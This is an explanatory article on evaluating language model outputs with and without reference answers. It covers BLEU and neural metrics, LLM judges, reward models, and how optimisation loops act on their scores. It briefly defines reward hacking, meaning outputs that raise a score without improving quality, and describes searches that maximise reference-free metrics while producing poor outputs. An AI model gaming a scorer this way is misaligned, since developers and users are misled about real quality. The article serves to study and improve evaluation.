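# Reference-based and reference-free evaluation of language model outputs, and how model-written examples steer optimisation

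## What references, judges and optimisation loops are

Developers score the outputs of language models to compare two models, to notice when an update has broken something, or to choose which of several drafts a user will see. Multiple-choice answers are easy to score, but most outputs are free text, and most requests have many good answers that can be worded in many ways. Reference-based evaluation deals with this by comparing an output with a reference, a text that someone has supplied as a correct or good answer to the same input. Reference-free evaluation scores the output without a reference.

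For a long time, developers usually scored an output with a formula that counted the words it shared with its reference. Now they often use a judge, a language model prompted or trained to score outputs or choose between them. A reward model is similar. Developers train it on preference data (records of which of two answers people or other models chose), and it returns a single number for an output, usually without any reference.

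Suppose a team wants to improve a customer-service assistant. It collects 200 typical questions, gets an ideal answer to each from a stronger model, and has a judge score the assistant's answers from 1 to 10 against those ideal answers. The average is 6.8. The team then has a model draft thirty new versions of the system prompt, the standing instructions that the assistant receives before every conversation. The team tests each version on the same questions and keeps the one with the highest average, 7.9. It can't tell from that average whether the assistant has become more accurate or has only picked up the stronger model's headings, length and habit of opening with a compliment.

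Teams do build such loops. The prompt-optimisation paper *P3* (2025) includes a judge prompt that takes the question, the assistant's answer and a reference answer, and asks for a correctness score from 1 to 10. A companion prompt tells a model to act as a prompt engineer. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changes the model instead of its prompt. DeepSeek-V3, a large model, wrote references for 60,000 instructions at a total cost of about 40 dollars, a price that makes it tempting to skip human writers. Two much smaller models then trained on verdicts made using those references.

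### Scoring with and without a reference

A reference-based score, s(x, y, r), is computed from the input x, the output y and the reference r. A reference-free score, s(x, y), is computed without a reference answer to compare the output with, though the scorer may still have instructions, a list of criteria or background documents.

If an assistant is asked what year the Suez Canal opened and answers 1859, a judge given the reference answer, "1869", can mark it wrong by comparing the dates. A judge without the reference has to know when the canal opened, and 1859 is an easy mistake to make because digging began that year. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends references for factual tasks on which the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable.

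In another example, a user asks for a short letter to a neighbour, Sam, about keeping his dog quiet at night. The assistant writes three sentences, which say that the dog has barked past eleven all week and the writer can't sleep, and politely ask Sam to keep it indoors overnight. The reference, written by a stronger model, makes the same request in 180 words, adding good wishes, praise for the dog and an invitation to chat over coffee. A judge given this reference has to decide whether leaving out the invitation is a fault, and the reference doesn't show which of its parts matter. Without the reference, the judge can still check that the letter is short and polite and makes the request. It settles everything else by its own taste, which may be no better a guide than the reference.

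Some writing tasks have no suitable reference. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) excludes one of its datasets, WP-Bench, from all reference-based tests for this reason.

The letter also shows the difference between content and style. Its content is its facts and its request to Sam. Its style is the features that can change while the content stays the same, such as length, layout, tone and phrasing. A 180-word version of the assistant's letter with the same facts and request would differ only in style. The distinction is useful even though the two overlap somewhat, since tone is a good part of the point in a letter to a neighbour.

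### The jobs an example text can do

Papers use the word "reference" for texts that serve at least five quite different purposes in a scorer. A text that suits one purpose can do harm when used for another.

An answer key, such as "1869", is used to check the final answer in an output, and the rest of the output hardly matters. For example, where a program can check the result, *Compute as Teacher* (2025), a method for training models without human-written answers, gives an output a score of 1 if its final answer equals the one in the reference and 0 if it doesn't.

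The 180-word letter is only one of many acceptable answers. Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025), in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, note that many tasks need several references per input because writers can express the same information in many ways, none necessarily better than the others. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, likewise distinguish news summarisation, where many different summaries are acceptable, from questions with a single answer. A scorer that treats one acceptable answer as the only correct one will give good outputs low scores for differing from it.

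A scored example, or exemplar, shows the judge how to grade by pairing an answer, or a set of answers, with a mark or verdict. It may answer the same input or a different one. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) uses a template that gives the judge a "reference answer that gets a score of 5" and a description of what each mark from 1 to 5 means. That answer is both a reference and an exemplar, since it answers the same question and fixes the top of the scale. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) describes exemplars that answer different inputs. The judge's prompt starts with example pairs of answers and the correct verdict on each, followed by the pair to be judged.

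A comparison answer is a fixed answer that the judge compares with every candidate. A model's score is the share of these comparisons that it wins. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two instruction-following benchmarks that Shi and colleagues use, compare each model's outputs with GPT-4's in this way. The comparison answer doesn't have to be correct or even good, but it does have to be the same for every model.

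Finally, an example text can be used to write a rubric, a list of criteria by which a judge grades an output. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 7 to 20 weighted criteria for each of a set of medical and scientific questions, using reference answers as a guide. In one version of their method, the judge checks each criterion separately, and the score is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all the criteria. A rubric for the letter might have "asks Sam to keep the dog in at night" as essential (weight 1.0), "says when the barking happens" as important (0.7) and "has a kind word for the dog" as optional (0.3). The three-sentence letter meets the first two and scores 1.7 / 2.0 = 0.85.

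The judge in that last arrangement never sees the reference, so the scoring is reference-free in form. But the reference still shapes the scoring, since a kind word for the dog is a criterion only because the stronger model included one. *Compute as Teacher* also turns references into yes-or-no criteria when no program can check the answer, on the grounds that this helps reward content rather than style. How much it helps depends on which features of the reference become criteria.

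### Who wrote the reference

In older work on text generation, people nearly always wrote or checked the references. Ito and colleagues still keep this at the core of their definition. But Gunjal and colleagues describe their reference answers as the work of "experts or stronger LLMs", and LLM-written references have become common.

A reference can come from a model stronger than the judge, as when Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o write references for eleven less capable judges. As a baseline, they also tested having the judge write its own reference before it saw the candidates. In *Compute as Teacher*, the reference comes from the model about to be trained. Exemplars can come from the same kinds of models. Li and colleagues needed example answers for each mark from 1 to 4, so they had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o take turns, one writing an answer to fit a mark's description and the other checking the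 fit.

Scoring is reference-based if the scorer compares outputs with a supplied answer, no matter who or what wrote it, and the scorer can reward resemblance to that answer. The terminology can obscure this. Researchers often call a model-written reference a pseudo-reference, and some call the whole method reference-free because no person wrote an answer. Ito and colleagues classify pseudo-references this way, and the subtitle of *Compute as Teacher* includes the phrase "reference-free supervision".

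### A reference is not a source

A source is the material that an output must be faithful to, such as the article to be summarised or the passages that a search has returned. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a user asked what it costs, on average, to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and replied that they did not settle the question. The reply reads as careful and honest, and a judge that was given only the reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When the judge was also given the passages, it flagged the reply because one passage gave a range of 100 to 300 dollars per square foot.

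Those passages are a source. A reference for the same question would be a finished answer, perhaps two sentences quoting the range and warning that prices vary by region. The source limits what the output may claim but doesn't determine how long it should be. The reference contains only some of the same facts, chosen by its writer and presented in the writer's style. A judge that has the source but no reference is therefore doing reference-free scoring, even if the source is long.

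### One output at a time, or two

Pointwise judging scores each output separately. In the sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, the judge is told to reason first and then give a whole number from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In pairwise judging, the judge sees two outputs for the same input and picks the better one.

Either kind of judging can be done with or without a reference. In pairwise judging with a reference, the judge compares two answers using a third as the standard. This differs from judging an output against a fixed comparison answer, which is itself one of the two answers being compared.

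Averaging can also turn a judge's pairwise choices into marks. Shi and colleagues sampled five answers to each instruction, had the judge compare all ten possible pairs, and averaged each answer's results. This took 600,000 judgments for 60,000 instructions, which helps explain why teams often prefer pointwise marks when they have a lot to score.

### Loops that act on the score

An optimisation loop produces outputs, scores them, and uses the scores to change the model, the prompt or the outputs, usually many times. Five kinds of loop matter most.

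- Best-of-n sampling changes neither the model nor the prompt. The model writes n answers to the same request, the scorer marks them all, and the user gets the one with the highest mark.
- Reinforcement learning changes the model. It samples answers, receives the score of each as a reward, and an update makes high-scoring answers more probable. Gunjal and colleagues, for instance, sampled 16 answers per question and had GPT-4o-mini mark them.
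- Preference optimisation also changes the model, but learns from pairs, one answer preferred and the other rejected. Its best-known form is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one without training a separate reward model.
- Prompt optimisation leaves the model's internal parameters alone and searches for better instructions, as in the customer-service case. The search need not involve references. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) has a judge compare the answers that two prompts produce, and brings in reference solutions only for the final evaluation.
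- Revision on feedback works on a single answer. The judge reports what is wrong with it, the model rewrites it, and the cycle may repeat. Kumar and colleagues ran up to three rounds.

Whatever the mechanism, the loop favours anything that raises the score. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026) reports gains of 2.8 to 6.7 points out of 100 on 2,541 legal questions when a single judge both guided the tuning and produced the final scores. Those gains could come from better legal answers or from answers that merely suited that judge. Reward hacking means raising the score without raising the quality it should measure. Style convergence is a narrower idea, in which a loop's outputs move closer to the style of a reference or exemplar than better content would require. The two often overlap, but a team that wants answers in the reference's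 style may welcome the convergence.

Papers on training add one more trap for the reader. Most of these methods penalise the model for straying too far from its starting point, the model as it was before optimisation, and the usual name for that starting model is the "reference model". Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, offers a book-length introduction to the methods themselves. In DPO the starting model enters through the quantity

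$$\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where the numerator is the probability that the model in training gives to the output y, the denominator is the probability that the starting model gives to it, and β sets how tightly training holds the two together. Training pushes this quantity up for the preferred answer and down for the rejected one, relative to each other. The subscript "ref" has nothing to do with a reference answer. Shi and colleagues use both senses in the same paper, with DeepSeek-V3's answers as "reference outputs" and the model they are about to train as the "reference model". Likewise, a "reference-free" variant of DPO is one whose formula drops the starting model, and the judge that picked its training pairs may well have had a reference answer in view.

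## Scoring an output by its overlap with a reference text

The simplest way to score an output against a reference is with a program that splits both texts into words, counts the short runs of words they share, and converts the counts into a score. This requires no judge. The best-known formula of this kind is BLEU, which Kishore Papineni and colleagues published in 2002 for machine translation. It takes very little compute, but it doesn't account for what the words mean.

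### BLEU on two short answers

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, BLEU takes the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. It then averages the four shares and multiplies the result by a penalty for short outputs. In the notation of *A Study in Improving BLEU Reference Coverage with Diverse Automatic Paraphrasing* (2020), slightly adapted, the formula is

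$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot \exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{4} \tfrac{1}{4} \log p_n\right), \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > \ell \\ e^{1-\ell/c} & \text{if } c \le \ell \end{cases}$$

where p_n is the share of matching n-grams, c is the length of the output and ℓ is the length of the reference. An n-gram earns credit no more often than it occurs in the reference, so "canal canal canal" gets one match and not three. This is called clipping. The average is geometric, which means that one very low share pulls the whole score down and a share of zero makes it zero. BP, the brevity penalty, is there because a very short output can match perfectly. Against an eleven-word reference that starts with the same words, "The Suez Canal opened" has four shares of 1, but its penalty is e^(1−11/4), or 0.17.

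Suppose the reference is "The Suez Canal opened in 1869 after ten years of digging". One answer copies it but gets the year wrong: "The Suez Canal opened in 1859 after ten years of digging." Another gets all the facts right in different words: "Digging took a decade, and the Suez Canal opened to ships in 1869." If we ignore capitals and punctuation, the two answers score as follows:

| | Near copy, wrong year | Paraphrase, right year |
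|---|---|---|
| Single words matched | 10 of 11 | 7 of 13 |
| Two-word runs | 8 of 10 | 4 of 12 |
| Three-word runs | 6 of 9 | 2 of 11 |
| Four-word runs | 4 of 8 | 1 of 10 |
| Brevity penalty | 1 | 1 |
| BLEU | 0.70 | 0.24 |

The wrong answer scores almost three times as high as the right one. The wrong year lowers the near copy's score by 0.30, but a harmless change can lower it just as much. If the answer had kept 1869 and written "10" instead of "ten", it would also have scored 0.70. In the paraphrase, changing 1869 to 1859 would lower the score only from 0.24 to 0.21, because few of its longer runs of words match the reference to begin with.

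Translation researchers reduce this problem by pooling the counts over a whole test set, so that accidents of wording partly cancel out. They designed BLEU to be used that way. A single answer may have no matching four-word run, in which case programs usually replace the zero with a small value, which is called smoothing. Scores for single sentences are still rough. *Polly Want a Cracker* (2019) gives an example in which the input was a question about hiring two private detectives to spy on each other. An unrelated question, "what would happen if earth collided with a black hole?", scored in the same low range as some true paraphrases because it opened with the same words as the input.

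### What the other metrics compare

ROUGE, a family of metrics for summaries, uses the same matches but divides by the length of the reference, so it measures how much of the reference the output covers, whereas BLEU measures how much of the output appears in the reference. One version, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The near copy above shares ten of the reference's eleven words in order and the paraphrase shares six, so the near copy still scores higher, even though it is wrong.

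Neither metric gives any credit for a synonym. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, illustrate the problem with the reference "people like foreign cars". BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars", although only the second means the same thing. Their metric replaces exact matching with embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model computes for each word (or piece of a word) from the sentence around it. Words with similar uses get similar lists. For each word in the reference, the program finds the most similar word in the output and averages these similarities:

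$$R = \frac{1}{|r|} \sum_{i \in r} \max_{j \in y} \mathbf{r}_i^{\top} \mathbf{y}_j$$

This calculation gives recall, precision is the same calculation starting from the output, and BERTScore combines the two. "Imported" can now match "foreign", but the same tolerance may be a drawback in the canal example. The years 1859 and 1869 appear in similar kinds of sentences, so their embeddings are probably close and the error may lower the score only slightly.

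*COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) trains a translation metric on human ratings. The metric turns the original sentence, the translation and the reference into one embedding each. A small network takes the translation's and the reference's embeddings, along with the differences and products that compare the translation with the other two texts, and learns to predict the score that a person gave. A second version is trained on pairs of translations to place the better one's embedding closer to both the original and the reference than the worse one's.

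Rei and colleagues tested the metrics on pairs of translations that people had already ranked. Their correlation figures imply that, for English to German, BLEU put about 62% of the pairs in the right order, BERTScore 68% and the pair-trained COMET 71%. Training a metric on human judgements can therefore correct some of the errors of word counts, but it also makes the metric depend on the translations and raters that supplied the training data.

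### Why more references help, and when they don't

Adding more references lets BLEU recognise more good wordings. It accepts an n-gram that occurs in any of the references, up to the largest number of times it occurs in a single one. With a second reference in the canal example, "After a decade of digging, the canal opened to ships in 1869", the paraphrase's score rises from 0.24 to 0.59. The near copy still scores higher, at 0.70, and the extra reference doesn't make the year count for more than any other word.

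Extra references also help only if they differ from each other in the right ways. Translators tend to follow the original sentence's order and structure, which often produces a slightly foreign-sounding style that linguists call translationese. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, showed how much it can distort scores. They used 22 systems that had translated English news into German for the 2019 competition at WMT, the main annual machine translation conference. Professional linguists wrote a second set of reference translations. Other linguists were then told to paraphrase both sets as much as they could without changing the meaning.

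Human raters found the paraphrases slightly less accurate than the translations, scoring the paraphrased official references 81.8 out of 100 and the originals 85.3. But the paraphrases made better references. With them, the rank correlation between BLEU's ranking of the 22 systems and the human ranking rose from 0.72 to 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement. On the previous year's competition it rose from 0.75 to 0.91. BLEU ranked Facebook's system, which human raters put first, sixth of the top seven with the official references and first with the paraphrased ones.

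A smaller test shows the effect of style more directly. Freitag and colleagues compared a basic translation system with two that produce more natural German, one trained on extra German text and one that uses a second model to rewrite its output.

| | Basic system | With rewriting | With extra German text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating | 84.5 | 86.1 | 87.8 |
| BLEU, official references | 39.4 | 34.6 | 37.9 |
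| BLEU, paraphrased references | 12.5 | 12.7 | 12.9 |

With the official references, BLEU gave the highest score to the system that people liked least. A team that relied on those scores would have rejected both improvements, and Freitag and colleagues wondered whether earlier researchers had done the same. With the paraphrased references, BLEU ranked the systems in the right order, though by small margins.

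The matching n-grams help to explain the difference. Facebook's system matched the official references most often on the German for ", he said.", which counts as four tokens because punctuation marks are counted as words. It had 28 matches. With the paraphrased references, the top matches were sequences such as "Wheeling, West Virginia", with three each. The paraphrased references removed most of the credit for following the original's sentence structure, and a larger share of the remaining credit was for names and facts.

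Adding references did not by itself have this effect. BLEU reached a correlation of 0.75 with both standard translations, compared with 0.76 with the second translation alone. When two translators share the same habits, using both makes those habits look more correct. This matters for model-written references too, since five answers from one model may be five wordings of a single style.

A reference can also bias human raters. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) confirmed earlier findings that crowd-workers tend to rank human translations lower when they diverge from the reference, and favour literal machine translations. So human ratings aren't an independent check on a metric if the raters saw the same reference.

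Translation researchers have largely moved on from BLEU, but they still use references. The organisers of WMT's 2022 metrics competition put "Stop using BLEU" in the subtitle of their report and recommended neural metrics instead. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) concluded that "references still help". It found that large language models did well at ranking whole translation systems, but older reference-based metrics did better at scoring individual passages.

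Better metrics can give biased scores when developers also use them to select outputs. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that its automatic scores may favour systems that use a metric for best-of-n sampling. The official ranking therefore came from human evaluation.

### BLEU against human preferences in chat

Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *BLEUBERI* that BLEU did surprisingly well at scoring chat answers. These ought to be harder for BLEU to score than translations, because two good answers to the same question may have very little in common.

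They used data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask a question, receive answers from two models and choose the one they prefer. They left out ties and very short or long texts, and sampled 900 cases. Nine models, from small open ones to Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude-3.7-Sonnet, then wrote reference answers to the questions. Some models refused some questions, which left 889 cases. For each case, they computed BLEU for both answers and predicted that the user had chosen the one with the higher score. Guessing would be right half the time.

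| Method | Agreement with users' choices |
|---|---|
| Always choose the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini-2.5-Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference from Claude-3.7-Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references | 74.2% |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model with 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

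The paper gives the larger reward model's figure as 77.6% in its results section, which is the number shown here, but as 75.6% in its introduction. BLEU with five references is therefore either 3.4 or 1.4 points behind. The abstract describes BLEU as matching strong reward models, without giving figures. That is a generous reading of the results section, although with 889 cases each percentage has a margin of error of about three points. With either figure, BLEU, a formula from 2002, came close to models trained on large collections of human preferences.

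Unlike the reward models, however, BLEU had reference answers from some of the strongest language models of the time, and its success depended heavily on them. With references from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, it did worse than choosing the longer answer. Ito and colleagues write in their survey that, in general, the quality of model-written references strongly affects any score that relies on them.

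The effect of the number of references is harder to determine. Chang and colleagues built up their sets one model at a time, starting with Gemini and DeepSeek-V3, then adding o4-mini, Claude and Qwen-Max. Agreement rose as they added references, but the fourth came from Claude, whose answers alone gave over 72% agreement. Using all five references improved agreement by at most about two points over the best single reference, and some of any gain may come from which models wrote the references rather than how many there were.

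BLEU can also do poorly when a strong model writes the references. On average, Gemini's references were 4.5 times as long as the answers they were used to score, and Claude's were 1.6 times as long. Chang and colleagues report that BLEU agreed less with users as the difference in length grew (a correlation of −0.78). They suggest that longer texts contain more unmatched n-grams, which obscure the useful ones.

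The brevity penalty may be another explanation. Take two answers of 200 and 250 words. With a 320-word reference, their penalties are 0.55 and 0.76, which gives the longer answer an advantage of about 1.4 to 1. With a 900-word reference, the penalties are 0.03 and 0.07, and the advantage grows to about 2.5 to 1. Choosing by BLEU is then close to choosing the longer answer, whatever the answers contain. Removing the penalty doesn't solve the problem, because Chang and colleagues found that neither the penalty nor the n-gram shares alone matched users' judgements well.

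They also compared subject areas, using 18,219 cases with Claude's answers as references. BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code, and did poorly on mathematics and reasoning. They attribute the poor results to the many ways of writing equivalent expressions (an answer of "0.5" gets no credit when the reference has "1/2") and to the program that splits text into words, which may handle equations badly.

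### Content and layout earn the same credit

Chang and colleagues, who later trained models with BLEU as the reward, conclude that BLEU works by rewarding factual accuracy and proper formatting, and their examples show both. In one, a user asked for the world's population in 2000, in both Ukrainian and English. The higher-scoring answer matched the reference's figure of 6.1 billion and its labels for the two languages. The other answer had a wrong figure and a different layout. This pair doesn't show which difference mattered more.

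The second example is more about layout. The user asked whether a piece of financial advice was fraudulent and wanted the reply as a JSON object, a structured format for data. Both answers correctly said that it was, but the one in JSON scored 8.7 out of 100 on BLEU and the one in plain sentences scored 2.7. The higher score was deserved, because the user had asked for JSON. But the JSON answer would have had the same advantage if the user hadn't mentioned the format and the reference happened to use it.

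Strong models tend to get the facts right and to write orderly answers with headings and lists. An answer that resembles theirs is therefore likely to be better, and as long as good content and orderly layout occur together, BLEU scores can match users' judgements by tracking either. ROUGE-L and BERTScore reached similar agreement with users in the same study, so the result doesn't depend on BLEU's formula. Averaging BLEU with a reward model's score did better than either alone. The reference evidently adds something that the reward model's score doesn't capture, which might be facts or a closer match to the way strong models write.

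To separate the effects of content and layout, researchers would need pairs in which the answer with better content matches the reference's layout less closely, such as correct facts in plain prose against a wrong fact in the reference's layout. Chang and colleagues used whatever answers Chatbot Arena's users had compared, so their agreement figures can't separate the two effects. The two canal answers are a small example of such a pair, and BLEU gave the higher score to the one with the wrong year.

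## Scoring an output without a reference

BLEU scores came close to matching users' preferences in chat only when strong models had written the references. A team often has no such reference. It may be unable to afford one, or the request may have so many good answers that comparing outputs with any single one would give misleading scores. The team can then use a reward model or a judge, whose standard of quality comes from its training and its prompt.

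### How a reward model and a judge reach a score

A reward model usually starts out as an ordinary language model. Developers replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number, s(x, y), and then train it on preference data. For two answers to the same input, the usual formula converts the difference between their scores into the probability that the first answer wins:

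$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s(x,\,y_1) - s(x,\,y_2))}}$$

Suppose the three-sentence letter to Sam about his dog scores 1.9 and the 180-word letter scores 1.1. The difference of 0.8 gives the short letter a 69% chance of being preferred. If the person who compared them chose the long one, training lowers the short letter's score and raises the long letter's. The predictions depend only on differences between scores, so a score of 1.9 means nothing by itself, and adding 10 to every score would leave the predictions unchanged.

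The training data usually records which answer people chose but not why. If people tended to choose answers with headings because those answers were more thorough, the reward model may learn to give higher scores for the headings themselves.

A prompted judge needs no training of this kind. Its prompt contains the request, the answer and grading instructions. The judge writes its reasoning and then a mark, which a program extracts from the text. The judge generates the mark like any other word, so several marks may each have some probability. If 7 has a probability of 0.2, 8 of 0.5 and 9 of 0.3, three runs can produce three different marks. A program that can read these probabilities can use their weighted average, 8.1, instead of a single generated mark.

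Ito and colleagues count flexibility as the main advantage of judges, since a new prompt is enough to adapt one to a new task or new criteria. They also describe reference-free metrics that depend on references during training. Some developers train a metric to predict the scores of a reference-based metric. Others label human references "good" and a model's outputs, or damaged copies of the references, "bad", and train on those labels. The trained metric needs no reference to score an output, but it may have learned to reward resemblance to the references in its training data.

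### What this kind of scoring suits

A question that a user has just typed has no reference answer, so a company that wants to flag doubtful answers before anyone reads them has to score them without references. References are also hard to use for conversation, even when there is time and money to write them, because many different replies can be good.

Some qualities can be scored without a reference. A translation's fluency doesn't depend on how somebody else translated the same sentence, and a summary's faithfulness depends on the article it summarises. To check faithfulness, the scorer can compare the output with its source, and Kumar and colleagues found that showing a judge the source made it much more accurate. Ito and colleagues point out that comparison with a source can't detect wordiness, repetition or rudeness. It also works poorly for stories, which are supposed to contain things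 that the prompt didn't.

Reference-free metrics can also be accurate. In the 2021 WMT metrics competition, some outperformed reference-based metrics in certain settings. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, acknowledge this result but argue that nobody should use such metrics to measure progress on a task, however well they correlate with human ratings.

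### The argument that a metric is a model

Deutsch and colleagues start by describing a text generator as a function that scores possible outputs for an input, combined with a search for the output with the highest score. A translation model, for example, assigns a probability to any candidate translation, and a search procedure looks for a probable one.

A reference-free metric is also a function of the input and the output and nothing else. So anyone could attach a search to it and use it as a generator:

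$$g(x) = \arg\max_{y} \; s(x, y)$$

A reference-free metric scores an output using only the input and the output, so a generator can search for the highest-scoring output for any input, though the search may be slow. It can't do this with a reference-based metric, because the score also depends on a reference that the generator doesn't have when it writes. Deutsch and colleagues conclude that scoring a model with a reference-free metric amounts to using one generation model to evaluate another.

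*On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* argues that reference-free metrics have three problems. Developers can search directly for outputs that score well, so a rising score may only reflect a better search. The metric will also give higher scores to outputs that resemble its own top-scoring output. Finally, an output that is better than the top-scoring one will receive a lower score.

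The first and third claims follow from the definition of a maximum, since no output can score higher than the highest-scoring one. The claim about similar outputs doesn't follow, because a metric could give its top-scoring output 10 and a near copy 2. Deutsch and colleagues present this claim as an intuition and test it.

### What the experiments found

They tested three metrics. Prism-src scores a translation by its average log-probability under a translation model, which measures how likely that model would be to write the same translation. COMET-QE is a version of COMET trained to predict human ratings from the original sentence and the translation, without a reference. QuestEval, which is for summaries, generates questions from the article and from the summary, tries to answer each set from the other text, and scores the summary by the share of correct answers.

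The translations came from the 2019 WMT competition, with 10 to 20 systems in each of 18 language pairs. The summaries came from two collections covering 16 and 25 systems, all working on news articles. Each metric needed a different search:

- For Prism-src, Deutsch and colleagues had the metric's own translation model translate the sentences.
- For COMET-QE, they took a list of candidate translations from Facebook's system and kept the one with the highest score.
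- For QuestEval, they built a summary from the article's own sentences, adding whichever sentence raised the score most until they reached a set length.

These methods are simple, but they scored higher than every competing system in all language pairs and on both summary collections. For German to English, the best competing system had a COMET-QE score of 0.347, while choosing from the list scored 0.478.

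The outputs weren't correspondingly good. The translations that maximised Prism-src were about average by BLEURT, a reference-based metric trained on human ratings. The summaries that maximised QuestEval had among the lowest ROUGE scores in one of the collections. For example, one German sentence in the translation data says that a man isn't ill, he just has a bad hangover. "Kater", the German word for hangover, also means tomcat, and the optimised translation was "he has only one powerful cat". That translation scored −0.4 on Prism-src, where higher is better, while the correct human translation scored −1.6.

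Human writing generally scored poorly. In German to English, only one system scored lower on Prism-src than the human translations, and nearly all the summarisation systems scored higher on QuestEval than the human summaries. The pattern was weaker for COMET-QE, and Deutsch and colleagues suspect that its training on human ratings helped, since those ratings covered some human translations. These comparisons depend on the human text being better. Nobody re-rated the outputs to check this, which Deutsch and colleagues say would have cost too much.

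The last experiment in "On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text" used the outputs that each metric scored highest as references. For Prism-src, BERTScore was used to compare every system's translations with those that maximised Prism-src, and the results were correlated with the systems' ordinary Prism-src scores. The average correlation was 0.95. It was 0.92 for COMET-QE and 0.88 for QuestEval, with a different similarity metric in place of BERTScore for QuestEval. The paper concludes that using one of these metrics is roughly equivalent to comparing outputs with a reference written by a model.

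If that's right, a team that uses such a metric to avoid model-written references is still relying on them. But the correlations don't quite prove it. Good translations of a sentence tend to resemble each other, so an unbiased metric would also give higher scores to systems whose outputs were closer to a good translation. To demonstrate bias, researchers need to show that a system ranks higher than it deserves because its outputs resemble the translations the metric would score highest. Agrawal and colleagues looked for this in Prism-src in 2021 and found no sign of it. Deutsch and colleagues maintain that the bias exists, but accept that the earlier study found no evidence of it harming the rankings.

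### How far the argument reaches today's judges

The formal part of the argument applies to every scorer that sees only the input and the output, including a teacher who marks essays without a model answer. Few people would call the teacher's marks worthless because a best possible essay exists in theory. The argument doesn't show how large a scorer's mistakes are, but it does show that a thorough search can find outputs that exploit them, which is a serious problem for optimisation loops.

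Prism-src is also an extreme case. Its model uses the same probabilities to write translations and to score them, so the translation it scores highest is the one it would write. A prompted judge doesn't necessarily score its own kind of output highest. It might write Sam a long letter full of compliments and still give a higher mark to a short one, because recognising that a letter is clear and polite takes less skill than writing one.

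*Fairness or Fluency?*, by Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), lets us estimate how closely one recent judge resembles Prism-src. Zhou and colleagues gave seven judges, including GPT-5.1, exam questions with a correct and an incorrect answer, and the two answers were often in different languages. When the question was in English, most judges were biased towards the English answer. They wanted to know whether this bias was really a preference for familiar text, which they measured by perplexity. A text has low perplexity for a model if the model can easily predict its words.

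For M-Prometheus-14B, a model trained to judge in several languages, the correlation between an answer's relative perplexity and the judge's preference was about −0.3 to −0.4. Prism-src would have a correlation of −1 on a log scale, since its score is the log-probability itself. A correlation of −0.4 means perplexity accounts for about 16% of the variation in the judge's preferences. The judge therefore favoured text it might have written, but other factors mattered more, including a separate bias towards English. These results are for short exam answers and may not hold for letters or reports.

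A judge may also have more knowledge than the model it grades. If a large model marks a small one's work, few outputs will be better than the judge's own, so the third consequence rarely matters. A developer can widen the gap by giving the judge the source or a search engine. A weaker judge may still be useful, since Ito and colleagues cite evidence from translation that a model can correctly rank others that outperform it on average. But a company testing the world's strongest model has no stronger model to use as a judge, and it has the most reason to worry about good work losing marks.

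### Leniency towards wrong answers

*LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on leniency. In experiments covering three languages, Kranti and Vajjala first tested each judge's knowledge of the task it was grading. They then had the judges mark answers correct or incorrect, with and without a reference in the prompt, and varied the reference's position.

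Without a reference, the judges tended to accept incorrect answers. Adding a reference reversed up to 85% of their verdicts in some settings, though the typical effect may be much smaller. On a subset of answers that people had also marked, the changed verdicts generally agreed with the human ones, so the judges weren't just becoming stricter.

One likely reason a judge accepts a wrong answer is that it can't answer the question correctly itself. A judge that can't give the year the Suez Canal opened may well accept the wrong date of 1859. *No Free Labels* (2025) found that judges agreed closely with experts only on questions the judges could answer correctly themselves. The judge and the model it grades may even have learned the same wrong date from similar training data, in which case a second judge from the same family would probably accept it too.

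Leniency also affects marks on a scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges, three of them trained specifically for judging, on 5,000 prompts and their responses. The judges' marks changed from run to run and clustered near the top of the scale. According to the paper, this is because most answers look strong when the judge sees them one at a time.

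Choosing between good outputs is harder when the judge gives many of them the same score. Suppose a model writes 16 drafts for best-of-n sampling and the judge gives nine of them the top mark. The choice among those nine is arbitrary, and another run might produce a different nine. Pairwise judging can help, but comparing every pair of 16 drafts takes 120 judgments instead of 16.

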